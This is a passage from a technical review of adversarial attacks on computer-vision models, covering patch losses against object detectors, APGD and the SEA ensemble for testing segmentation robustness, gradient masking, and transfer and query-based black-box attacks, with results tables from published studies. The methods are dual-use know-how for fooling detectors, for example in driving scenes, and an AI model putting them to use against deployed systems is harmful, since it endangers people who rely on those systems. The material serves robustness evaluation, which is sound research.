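Nguyen and colleagues describe this method, although their printed formula leaves the transformation out of the loss. Like the mean over boxes, this average can obscure individual cases. For example, one patch might leave a person's score at 0.1 in half the views and 0.9 in the rest, while another leaves it at 0.4 in all of them. The second patch has the lower average, 0.4 against 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.25 it never hides the person, while the first does so in half the views.

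Patch losses often also include total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages noisy patterns that a camera may not capture. Lian and colleagues square the differences, while others take absolute values. A jump from black to white adds 1 to the total in both versions. If the same change is spread over ten equal steps, it still adds 1 with absolute values but only 0.1 with squares, so squaring favours gradual changes.

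### One loss, different effects on different detectors

An ablation from April 2026 shows how much the value of a term can depend on the detector. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, introduced AdvAD, whose loss multiplies the mean confidence by a cross-entropy on the class scores and adds total variation. They built the patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and also tested it on SSD, which played no part in the optimisation. These are the mAP scores left by the attack:

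| Loss | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |
| Without the class term | 23.32 | 34.23 | 30.29 |
| Without total variation | 25.04 | 37.81 | 31.87 |

Removing the class term weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN but slightly strengthened it on YOLOv5 and SSD, although the paper says that removing it weakens the attack. Averaged over the three detectors, the class term strengthens the attack by about one point, all of it from Faster R-CNN. Total variation had a larger benefit on Faster R-CNN, even though these digital tests involved no camera. Smoothness evidently doesn't have to weaken the attack. The smaller differences could be chance, since the table gives a single figure for each case.

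An objective that closely follows one detector's pipeline can work poorly for comparing detectors. Lowering objectness is a natural way to test YOLOv3, but it would make Faster R-CNN look robust for reasons mostly unrelated to robustness. An attack on proposals can't run on a one-stage detector, and an attack on NMS has no purpose against DETR. Someone testing a single known model can accept this dependence on the pipeline to get a loss that matches the failure they care about. Comparing several models would require a suitable loss for each and the same measure of damage for all.

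Losses on the final output are more portable, though less so than the label "model-agnostic" suggests. NumbOD's class term needs a background probability, which YOLO-style detectors don't have, so it must take a different form there. *NumbOD* also says that PGD and DAG can't be applied directly to one-stage detectors, and omits both from its comparison on VFNet, a one-stage model. But *LipSSD* ran both on SSD, which is also one-stage. PGD only needs a differentiable loss, and DAG's logit difference works on any set of classified candidates. On COCO, VFNet's mAP fell to 5.49 under NumbOD and 12.85 under TOG, but without PGD and DAG the comparison can't show that NumbOD's objective is the best one for that detector.

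## Gradient methods and evaluation with several attacks

A well-chosen loss won't help an attacker much if the optimiser fails to increase it. In PGD, the attacker chooses a step size that stays fixed, however many iterations remain and whether or not the loss is still rising. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how much this choice matters for image classifiers. In their tests, PGD's loss levelled off after a few iterations except with tiny steps, which did no better in the end, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

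### How APGD chooses its step

Croce and Hein replaced PGD's fixed step with a rule, and called the result APGD. The first step is twice the budget, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. APGD then checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 iterations come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
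- The highest loss so far hasn't improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD didn't halve the step there.

The second rule catches cycles that would pass the first rule forever, such as three small rises in the loss followed by one large fall. After halving the step, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8 grey levels, the step starts at 16 and can shrink to about 0.06. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

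The checkpoints scale with the planned number of iterations, so a longer run spends more iterations exploring. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher, so a 300-iteration run stopped after 100 iterations gives a weaker attack than a run planned for 100.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended classifiers. They used cross-entropy, the gap between the best wrong logit and the correct one, and a rescaled version of that gap called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The PGD row below is the version that most often did best. The figures are average accuracies after the attack:

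| | Cross-entropy | Logit gap | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching to APGD with the same loss lowers accuracy by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with the same optimiser lowers it by four or five. The loss therefore mattered more on these classifiers, but an attack on a classifier has to change only one label per image. The optimiser can matter much more for segmentation networks, where an attack has to change hundreds of thousands of pixel labels.

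### Starting with too large a budget

On segmentation networks, APGD sometimes got stuck whatever the loss. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* argues that the gradients themselves were useful, because accuracy still fell to zero as the budget grew. Croce, Singh and Hein therefore start the attack with a budget that is too large and shrink it in stages. For a final budget of 12 grey levels and 300 iterations, the schedule is:

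| Stage | Budget | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 90 |
| 2 | 18 | 90 |
| 3 | 12 | 120 |

At the end of each stage, the attack clips the perturbation to the next, smaller budget and continues. If a pixel value has risen by 20, clipping reduces the increase to 18, and later to 12. The final image stays within the real budget, but the search reaches it from larger perturbations that had already caused many errors.

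Three ways of using 300 attack iterations were compared on one adversarially trained UPerNet: a single run with a shrinking perturbation budget, a single run with a constant budget, and three runs of 100 iterations from different random starting points. The shrinking budget gave the lowest accuracy for almost every loss, and its lead was larger at 12 grey levels than at 8. Random restarts are the usual remedy on classifiers, but here they were less effective than the shrinking budget for the same number of iterations. The test covers only one network, so it doesn't establish that the same schedule is best for others.

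### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation need a different kind of optimiser. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, write the problem with one constraint for each of the $n$ pixels:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_i(x+\delta)\le 0\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,n,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^D$$

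Here $D$ is the number of pixel values, and $d_i$ is positive while pixel $i$ is classified correctly and negative once it is misclassified. $d_i$ is the DLR with its sign reversed (the full method also requires a small margin). A full-size Cityscapes image has more than two million of these constraints. Older attacks on classifiers search over a single penalty weight, an approach that doesn't extend to this many constraints.

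Their attack, ALMA prox, gives each pixel its own penalty and its own multiplier $\mu_i$, which it adjusts after every iteration:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty + \sum_i m_i\,P(w\,d_i;\ \rho_i,\mu_i)$$

$P$ is a penalty that grows with $d_i$, $\rho_i$ controls its shape, and $w$ scales all the constraints together. The attack raises $w$ if too few pixels are wrong and lowers it otherwise. The multipliers give pixels different weights, as the segmentation losses described earlier do. But those losses set a pixel's weight from its current prediction or the stage of the attack, while a multiplier also depends on how that pixel has responded so far.

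If a pixel never changes class, its multiplier could keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation. Rony and colleagues count an attack as successful when 99% of pixels are misclassified, so not every pixel has to change. The mask $m_i$ gradually drops the most resistant ones, up to 1% of all pixels by the last iteration, or about 21,000 in a full-size Cityscapes image.

The size of the perturbation causes a separate difficulty. Only the largest pixel change determines the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so ordinary gradient descent on the norm would shrink one value and leave the rest alone. ALMA prox first takes a gradient step on the penalties, to reach some $\delta$, and then solves a small problem exactly:

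$$\min_p\ \tfrac12\|p-\delta\|_2^2+\lambda\|p\|_\infty\quad\text{with } x+p \text{ a valid image}$$

The solution to this proximal step clips every change at a common level $\beta$. Suppose $\delta$ is (5, 4, 1) and $\lambda$ is 3, and ignore the limits on valid pixel values. Clipping must remove a total of $\lambda$, so $\beta$ is 3 and the result is (3, 3, 1). PGD also clips changes, but at a level the attacker fixes beforehand. In ALMA prox, the level depends on the current perturbation, and the penalties raise it again if too many pixels are classified correctly again.

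Rony and colleagues found that the average perturbation on Cityscapes was below one grey level for every model they tested. In one example, a perturbation of 0.53 grey levels caused the network to misclassify over 99% of pixels. However, they report that computing a gradient for one large network on a full-size image takes about 22 gibibytes of memory, and that attacks of this kind can take tens or hundreds of seconds per image.

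ALMA prox performs much worse on robust networks. Croce and colleagues compared it with APGD on the masked cross-entropy, using 160 VOC images and the same 99% criterion. The two attacks performed similarly on an ordinary network. On an adversarially trained network, with a budget of 32 grey levels, APGD succeeded on every image, while ALMA prox failed on 77% of them even though it ran for 500 iterations and APGD for 300. ALMA prox can therefore greatly overestimate the perturbation needed to attack a robust network. Croce and colleagues used its default settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

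### Was it the loss or the optimiser?

As described earlier, CosPGD did much more damage when Matyasko and colleagues ran it than when Croce and colleagues did, apparently because both the optimiser and the weight formula had changed. SegPGD, whose loss stayed the same, helps to separate these causes on other networks and budgets:

| Robust network and budget | CosPGD, Croce | CosPGD, Matyasko | SegPGD, Croce | SegPGD, Matyasko |
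|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC, 4 | 89.0% | 88.8% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| UPerNet, VOC, 8 | 77.8% | 73.1% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| UPerNet, VOC, 12 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| UPerNet, ADE20K, 12 | 19.5% | 3.9% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Segmenter, ADE20K, 12 | 25.6% | 9.6% | 17.4% | 10.4% |

The better optimiser made no difference to SegPGD at a budget of 4 on VOC, but lowered accuracy by more than nine points at 12. On the ADE20K UPerNet, it made almost no difference to SegPGD even at 12, while accuracy under CosPGD fell by nearly 16 points. A change of optimiser is unlikely to explain that, so the weight formula is the more likely cause. Evidently, an optimiser's effect can't be measured once and then subtracted from other comparisons.

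The step sizes in the older study were also a handicap. Croce and colleagues chose them with a small search at budgets of 4 and 8 grey levels, then extrapolated to the other budgets. At a budget of 12, where the largest discrepancies appear, the step was 1.5 grey levels, about an eighth of the budget. At a budget of a quarter of a grey level, the step was 0.2, about four fifths of the budget. PGD can hardly make fine adjustments when the step is that large relative to the budget, so the baselines may also have been too weak at the smallest budgets. Matyasko and colleagues didn't repeat the tests at those budgets on the same network.

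### SEA and the worst case over several attacks

Even with a good optimiser, no single loss finds every weakness, so researchers run several attacks and keep the most damaging result for each image. Croce and Hein made this a standard test for classifiers, called AutoAttack. It combines APGD on two losses with a method that looks for small perturbations and a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries without using gradients. They tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for all but two, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was over ten points for 13 of them.

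The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), by Croce and colleagues, is the counterpart for segmentation. It runs APGD with the shrinking budget for 300 iterations on each of three losses: the masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the Jensen-Shannon loss. To find the worst-case accuracy, SEA keeps the attacked version of each image with the fewest correctly classified pixels.

For mIoU, as explained earlier, the choice can't be made one image at a time. With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of VOC, there are about $10^{691}$ combinations. SEA uses a greedy search instead:

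1. Give every image the attack with the lowest mIoU over the whole test set.
2. Shuffle the images and go through them one by one.
3. Switch an image to another attack if that lowers the overall mIoU.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a full round brings no improvement.

The search usually takes five to ten rounds and very little compute, because it only needs the stored pixel counts for each image and attack. It can miss an improvement that requires changing two images at once, so the true worst case for the same three attacks could be lower.

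Combining attacks can help even when one of them looks redundant. On the robust VOC UPerNet at a budget of 12, the Jensen-Shannon attack left 38.6% of pixels correct and the masked attack 31.5%. Choosing the better of the two for each image left 29.4%, so the Jensen-Shannon attack must have lowered accuracy more on some images. All three attacks together left 28.1%.

That final figure is 17.2 points below SegPGD's original 45.3%, the largest improvement over SegPGD that Croce and colleagues report. But SEA ran for 900 iterations to SegPGD's 300 and used a better optimiser. Later results from Matyasko and colleagues make it possible to divide the difference by cause. Giving SegPGD the better optimiser accounts for 9.4 points, more than half of the ensemble's apparent advantage. Changing its loss to the masked cross-entropy accounts for another 4.4, and adding the other two attacks accounts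 for the last 3.4.

The combined Tsallis attacks by Matyasko and colleagues left only 27.2% accuracy on this network, so SEA had missed some of the possible damage. A longer run of SEA couldn't have revealed this, as increasing the iterations per loss from 300 to 500 lowered its scores by only about 0.1 points.

### DDC-AT after stronger attacks

DDC-AT, the defence with extra training branches, had looked fairly robust under short attacks. Croce and colleagues tested a DDC-AT version of PSPNet that labels 92.8% of VOC pixels correctly on clean images. At a budget of 2 grey levels, a quarter of the budget usual in its tests, it kept this much:

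| Attack | Accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 7.1% | 3.9 |
| SegPGD | 3.9% | 2.2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| SEA | 0.2% | 0.1 |

The paper says that SegPGD still indicates robustness at this budget, but this overstates the robustness of a network with 3.9% accuracy. The defence fails against every attack in the table, and the choice of loss only affects whether a few per cent of pixels are still classified correctly.

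The choice of attack made a much bigger difference in an earlier test by Halmosi and Jelasity on Cityscapes. The untargeted form of their hybrid attack, CIRA+, raises both the cross-entropy and the similarity between the network's internal features and a random vector. A random vector has little in common with almost any real image's features, so moving towards it disrupts them. They compared DDC-AT with a network trained on PGD images alone, at a budget of about 8 grey levels:

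| mIoU | DDC-AT | PGD training, attacked images only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.70 | 42.47 |
| PGD, 6 iterations | 28.70 | 19.01 |
| PGD, 120 iterations | 14.28 | 11.32 |
| CIRA+, 120 iterations | 0.53 | 13.79 |
| Worst attack for each image | 0.51 | 10.13 |

After 120 iterations of PGD, DDC-AT still looks more robust than the other network, but under CIRA+ it looks less robust. CIRA+ is weaker than PGD on the other network, so an evaluator who ran only one of these attacks would have misjudged one of the networks.

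DDC-AT's training did make it more robust, but only against tiny perturbations. With perturbations of a quarter of a grey level on VOC, the strongest attack that Matyasko and colleagues ran left it with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 32.4% for an ordinary PSPNet. The figures were 27.7% and 4.2% at half a grey level, and 2.3% and 0.1% at one grey level.

### What survives

Croce and colleagues also trained networks that hold up under SEA. They start from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) taken from a classifier that is already robust, then apply adversarial training with a budget of 4. These are the accuracies of UPerNet on VOC under SEA:

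| Starting backbone | PGD steps | Epochs | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% | 22.0% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% | 23.7% |

When training is short and uses little compute, a model with a robust backbone gains a good deal of robustness, while one with an ordinary backbone gains almost none. With five PGD steps and six times as many epochs, the ordinary backbone gives nearly the same robustness, which suggests that the robust backbone mainly saves training time. The robust classifier must be trained first, but public versions exist.

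The results under attack look weaker in mIoU than in accuracy. The fourth network's mIoU falls from 75.2 to 34.6 at a budget of 8, and to 5.5 at 12. A PSPNet trained the same way keeps 50.6% accuracy at 8, while DDC-AT keeps none. But the PSPNet's training also used more attack steps than DDC-AT's and no clean images, so the backbone alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Ten attacks on 22 defended networks

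In a 2024 study subtitled "Trying Harder Pays Off", Halmosi and colleagues attacked 22 adversarially trained networks at a budget of 8. They used ten methods, including ALMA prox, two versions of DAG and the four attacks in an early version of SEA, and kept the most damaging result for each image. The networks trained on half clean and half attacked images classified almost no pixels correctly, whether the defence was DDC-AT, PGD training or SegPGD training.

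To check the cause, they retrained the PGD and SegPGD versions on attacked images only. For PSPNet on VOC, this raised accuracy after the attack from 0.51% to 39.25% with PGD training and from 0.19% to 46.15% with SegPGD training. But clean mIoU fell from 66.73 to 24.31 with PGD training and from 51.59 to 23.27 with SegPGD training.

Even the gain in robust accuracy is partly misleading, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in these images. A network that labelled every pixel as background would score about 74% under any attack, higher than any of the defended VOC networks in the study. On foreground pixels alone, the SegPGD-trained network's accuracy under attack is only 9.06%, compared with 55.50% for the larger of two robust-backbone networks from Croce and colleagues.

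That larger network kept 70.57% accuracy over all pixels under the ten attacks, close to the 71.0% it kept under SEA. The two studies crop images differently, so the small gap may not be meaningful, but the similar results make it less likely that SEA missed a major weakness.

Halmosi and colleagues found another kind of weakness by averaging mIoU image by image instead of pooling the pixels. Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 9,900 pixels and another a bird of 100, and an attack erases only the small one. The pooled IoU for "bird" is 0.99, but the average over the two images is 0.5. For the smaller robust-backbone network, pooled mIoU fell from 72.09 to 32.79 under attack, while the image-by-image version fell from 74.07 to 13.20. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that such networks still segment large objects under attack but lose small ones, and their pictures of birds show this.

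Part of the fall could come from how the score treats classes that an image doesn't contain. The printed formula averages over all classes in every image, but doesn't specify how to handle absent ones. If an absent class enters the average as soon as the network predicts one pixel of it, a single wrong pixel lowers the score of an otherwise perfect two-class image from 1 to about 0.67. A drop caused by scattered false labels could then be mistaken for one caused by lost objects.

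Two of the study's tables give the same figures under different attack names, so it is hard to tell which attack works best. The results for all attacks combined are the same in both tables, and they show that using many attacks brings a modest benefit on the more robust networks. For DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, trained only on SegPGD images, accuracy was 72.12% under the best single attack and 68.76% under all ten together.

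### When the gradients are hidden

All three attacks in SEA depend on gradients, so a defence can look robust through gradient masking, which makes its gradients useless without making its predictions harder to change. Croce and Hein demonstrated this with a classifier whose logits were so large that the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant changed none of its predictions, but the same PGD attack then found far more errors.

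The DLR avoids this particular problem because it divides one logit difference by another:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, but the magnitude of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the correct logit drops from 0.335 to about $10^{-44}$.

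SEA's losses don't have this protection. The masked cross-entropy, its balanced version and the Jensen-Shannon loss all use softmax probabilities, so very large logits would weaken all three at once. The early version of SEA that Halmosi and colleagues used had a fourth loss, not included in the final version, that first rescaled each pixel's logits to a fixed length to remove the effect of their size.

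SEA also has no black-box attack like the one in AutoAttack, so Croce and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate the robustness of defences that mask their gradients. They consider this unlikely for adversarially trained networks, and one of their checks supports them. On ADE20K at a budget of 12, their robust Segmenter kept 57.4% accuracy against perturbations built on a different, less robust Segmenter, but only 8.9% against SEA. Masking would have been a likely explanation if the transferred perturbations had done more damage than those built with the network's own gradients, as happened with CRF-RNN. The check can't rule out masking, because perturbations often transfer badly between networks.

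Halmosi and Jelasity suspected that DDC-AT masks its gradients, because PGD was much less effective against it than CIRA+. Later results suggest that the gradients were at least partly usable. Matyasko and colleagues attacked a Cityscapes DDC-AT network with plain cross-entropy and with CosPGD, using the same optimiser and a perturbation size of one grey level. Cross-entropy left 16.2% accuracy and CosPGD left 3.0%. Both attacks use gradients from the network's output, so a poor choice of loss accounted for much of the apparent robustness.

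### Applying the same approach to detectors

AutoAttack tests classifiers and SEA tests segmentation networks. Their losses assume a fixed set of labels, so neither can run unchanged on a detector's list of boxes. APGD itself needs only a differentiable loss, so an evaluator could use it to raise the class and box losses and to run vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks. DETA's collapse under AFOG's vanishing attack showed that testing with one objective isn't enough.

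Like mIoU, AP pools all the test images, so combining attacks by keeping the one with the lowest AP on each image may not give the lowest mAP overall. For example, a false box with a score of 0.6 does more damage if most correct boxes in other images score 0.5 than if they score 0.9. SEA's greedy search could handle this, but it would have to rank the boxes again for each trial switch, whereas for mIoU it only adds up pixel counts.

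## Combining the losses of several models when the victim is hidden

Most of the attacks described so far compute gradients through the model they are meant to fool. In the black-box setting, the attacker has only surrogate models or the victim's outputs, so the objective can't simply be the victim's training loss.

### Why a perturbation for one detector often fails on another

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, built perturbations on Faster R-CNN with three gradient attacks and tested them on three other detectors. These are the mAP scores on COCO, on a scale from 0 to 1:

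| Attack on Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Dispersion (internal features) | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| DI-FGSM (box loss) | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| TI-FGSM (box loss) | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

All three attacks nearly destroyed Faster R-CNN's output, but even the best of them took only 5 to 15 points off the other detectors.

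The linear approximation behind FGSM helps explain this. Let $s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and $v$ the gradient of the victim's. A sign step computed on the surrogate changes the victim's loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{sign}(s_j)$. Suppose every entry of $v$ has the same absolute size. If the two gradients agree in sign at 55% of the pixel values, the other 45% work against the attack. The net effect is then 10% of the effect of a step computed on the victim itself, and it falls to zero at 50% agreement.

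*A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that transfer was strongest after about 20 iterations and then weakened as the attack overfitted to the surrogate. Perturbations also transferred best between detectors with similar backbones.

Transfer from a single surrogate can still work well. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), perturbations built on YOLOv8x had success rates of 80% on Faster R-CNN, 84% on RetinaNet and 74% on a detector with a Swin Transformer backbone, compared with 16% for DAG. But DAG is a weak baseline in this test because it stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies every target, which leaves little margin for fooling a different model.

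### One loss 60 times as large as another

An attacker with $N$ surrogates can minimise a weighted sum of their losses on the target output:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(f_i(x+\delta),\,y^*)$$

Attackers combine losses in the hope that an image that fools several models depends less on the quirks of any one. Equal weights are reasonable for classifiers because every model uses cross-entropy and the losses have similar values. But detectors differ in their loss terms, weights and numbers of candidates. On 500 PASCAL VOC images, Cai and colleagues found that YOLOv3's targeted loss was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN.

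If the gradients differ by a similar factor, YOLOv3's gradient determines the direction of the step at almost every pixel value where the two gradients have opposite signs. With equal weights and a budget of 10 grey levels, the attack succeeded on 91.5% of images against YOLOv3 but only 27.9% against Faster R-CNN, even though it used the gradients of both.

The remedy is to choose weights that make every weighted loss equal at the start of the attack. If $\alpha_i\mathcal{L}_i = K$ for every model, then $\alpha_i = K/\mathcal{L}_i$. Requiring the weighted losses to add up to the same total as the original ones gives $NK = \sum_j\mathcal{L}_j$, so

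$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_j}{N\,\mathcal{L}_i}$$

Each weight is the average loss divided by that model's own loss. If YOLOv3 has a loss of 60 and Faster R-CNN has a loss of 1, the average is 30.5, so YOLOv3 gets a weight of 30.5/60, or about 0.51, and Faster R-CNN gets a weight of 30.5. Both weighted losses are then 30.5. As with the pixel weights in segmentation attacks, only the ratio of the weights affects PGD.

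With these weights, a small step changes the total by $K\sum_i \Delta\mathcal{L}_i/\mathcal{L}_i$. Equal percentage reductions therefore count equally at the start of the attack, so lowering YOLOv3's loss from 60 to 54 counts as much as lowering Faster R-CNN's from 1 to 0.9. But PGD follows the gradients, and these weights don't guarantee that the two models' gradients have the same size. Rescaling each model's gradient directly is an obvious alternative, but Cai and colleagues don't test it.

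### Letting the victim adjust the weights

Balancing uses no information about the victim. Cai and colleagues add an outer search for the weights whose perturbation gives the victim the lowest loss on the target:

$$\alpha^\star = \arg\min_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{victim}}\big(f_{\text{victim}}(x^\star(\alpha)),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $x^\star(\alpha)$ is the attacked image that PGD produces with weights $\alpha$. The search works like this:

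1. Start from the balanced weights.
2. Run PGD on the surrogates and send the resulting image to the victim.
3. Stop if the attack has succeeded.
4. Otherwise raise or lower one model's weight by a fixed amount, keep the value that gives the lowest victim loss, and move on to the next model.

With two surrogates, the search adjusts only two numbers, while a search over pixels adjusts hundreds of thousands, so a handful of queries can be enough. Each query requires a new attack on all the surrogates, which took about half a second with two detectors and one second with five.

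The tests used up to five queries at a budget of 10 grey levels and the success condition described earlier (an IoU above 0.3). The last column averages RetinaNet, DETR and three other hidden detectors:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | RetinaNet | DETR | Five victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN alone | 74.7% | not used | 31.3% | 10.6% | 28.7% |
| Both, equal weights | 27.9% | 91.5% | 11.6% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
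| Both, weight search only | 61.4% | 99.4% | 24.3% | 15.4% | 24.2% |
| Both, balancing only | 71.1% | 85.7% | 30.9% | 12.2% | 27.9% |
| Both, balancing and search | 86.0% | 96.9% | 53.2% | 29.0% | 48.7% |

Balancing nearly triples the average success rate on the victims but lowers the rate on YOLOv3 by six points. The balanced pair still does no better than Faster R-CNN alone. Without queries, then, adding YOLOv3 as a second surrogate brought no clear benefit, and balancing mainly reversed the drop caused by giving it too much influence.

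The search adds another 21 points. Some of this gain may come from having several attempts, since each query tests a new perturbation and a single success is enough. On RetinaNet, two independent attempts with a 30.9% chance each would succeed 52% of the time, close to the 53.2% the search achieved with up to five. Real attempts on the same image aren't independent, so this doesn't prove the search is useless. A control that used the same number of queries with random weights would separate the effect of extra attempts from that of the search, but the ablation doesn't include one.

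Adding surrogates helped more once the attacker could query the victim. With five surrogates and five queries, success rose to 68.9% on RetinaNet and 53.2% on DETR, though the fifth surrogate added almost nothing on RetinaNet. The choice of surrogate also matters. At a budget of 20, replacing YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR raised success on DETR from 48.0% to 56.0% but slightly lowered it on Libra R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN.

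The search compares values of the victim's loss, but Cai and colleagues don't say how the attacker gets them from a hidden detector. Computing a detector's training loss requires the raw candidates, which the final list of boxes leaves out. An attacker who sees only that list would need a substitute for the loss, such as the highest confidence for the target class near the chosen object.

### Segmentation surrogates already share a loss

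Balancing has much less effect in segmentation because the surrogates all use cross-entropy over the pixels, so their losses have similar values. Losses of 2.0 and 2.5, for example, would get weights of 1.125 and 0.9. The outer search can still help by favouring the surrogates whose perturbations work best on the victim.

Cai and colleagues attacked PSPNet and DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes at a budget of 8, with ResNet backbones of 50 or 101 layers. The untargeted attack left these mIoU scores:

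| Attack | PSPNet-50 | PSPNet-101 | DeepLabV3-50 | DeepLabV3-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.92 | 78.28 | 79.12 | 77.12 |
| PSPNet-50 as the only surrogate | 3.43 | 24.18 | 5.05 | 25.74 |
| Six surrogates, no queries | 3.62 | 4.91 | 4.02 | 4.84 |
| Six surrogates, 20 queries | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

The first PSPNet-50 figure for the single surrogate is a white-box result, because the surrogate and the victim are the same network. The perturbation made with this surrogate transferred well to DeepLabV3 with the same backbone but much less well to PSPNet with the larger backbone, so the backbone mattered more than the segmentation design.

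The same pattern is stronger on PASCAL VOC. Without queries, six surrogates with 50-layer backbones reduced PSPNet-101's mIoU to 24.28, and a single surrogate with a 101-layer backbone reduced it to 24.76. With 20 queries, switching all six surrogates to 101-layer backbones lowered the mIoU from 18.07 to 4.04. The dynamic scale attack, an earlier method, reduced it to 12.32 using only DeepLabV3-50 and no queries, so a better attack on one surrogate can beat a larger ensemble with queries.

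In the targeted test, the goal was to relabel the region of the image's largest class, often road or building, as a single unlikely class. On PSPNet-101, one surrogate gave 10.2% of the region's pixels the desired label. Five surrogates raised this to 23.9%, and adding 20 queries raised it to 69.1%. On PSPNet-50, the corresponding figures were 39.2%, 52.2% and 92.9%. Queries helped more than extra surrogates here, although the attacker again had 20 attempts to choose from.

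Perturbations built only on detectors had little effect on segmentation networks, or vice versa. Cai and colleagues therefore combined two detectors and two segmentation networks as surrogates, and attacked RetinaNet and PSPNet with the same perturbed image. The success rate on both tasks was between 60% and 70% with a perturbation budget of 10, and above 80% with a budget of 20.

### Searching with the victim's outputs alone

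An attacker without surrogate models has to change the image, score the result with the objective, and keep the change if the score improves. The score doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can include post-processing and hard thresholds.

The parallel rectangle flip attack (PRFA), from 2022, was by its own account the first query-based attack designed for detectors. It compares each returned box $b$ with each reference box $g$ of the same class. If the box's confidence is $s$ and the highest score of any other class is $s'$, the pair contributes

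$$h = \begin{cases}\text{IoU}(b,g) & \text{if } s\ge 0.9\\ \lambda\,(s-s') & \text{if } s<0.9\end{cases}$$

The search therefore tries to move very confident boxes and to lower the confidence of the rest. Switching between these two goals can make the search discard a change that helps the attack. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, a box with an IoU of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.91 contributes 0.7. If a change lowers its confidence to 0.89 while another class scores 0.05, the box contributes 0.84, so the search discards the change.

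PRFA changes rectangles near the detected objects, starting with several at a time. Covering a region helps stop a neighbouring box from replacing the attacked one. Liang and colleagues tested it on 100 COCO images with a perturbation budget of about 13 grey levels and a limit of 4,000 queries per image. On Faster R-CNN, it cut mAP from 0.51 to 0.21 using 3,331 queries on average. Square Attack, a random search originally designed for classifiers, cut it to 0.28 using 3,786 queries, and NES, which estimates gradients from queries, cut it to 0.49 using 4,000. All three minimised the same score, so the differences come from the search method. PRFA's perturbations also transferred better than those from the gradient attacks, reducing mAP to 0.30 on ATSS, 0.22 on YOLOv3 and 0.27 on FCOS, but Liang and colleagues don't give the gradient attacks' budget in this comparison.

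GARSDC, a later method from the same group, changes the objective as well as the search. It lowers the class margins of correct detections and preserves existing false ones, on the theory that false boxes block new correct boxes. Using this objective in PRFA lowered mAP from 0.31 to 0.27 on one detector and from 0.31 to 0.28 on another. The full method starts from perturbations made on Faster R-CNN and SSD, so it isn't a pure query attack. Across six detectors, it left mAP about 12 points lower than PRFA did and used about 1,000 fewer queries per image.

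Guo and colleagues use a score that follows their success condition more directly. For each object, they take the highest confidence of any box of the right class that overlaps it enough, or zero if there is none, and add these values up:

$$F = \sum_t\ \max_{j:\ c_j=c_t,\ \text{IoU}(b_j,g_t)\ge\tau} s_j$$

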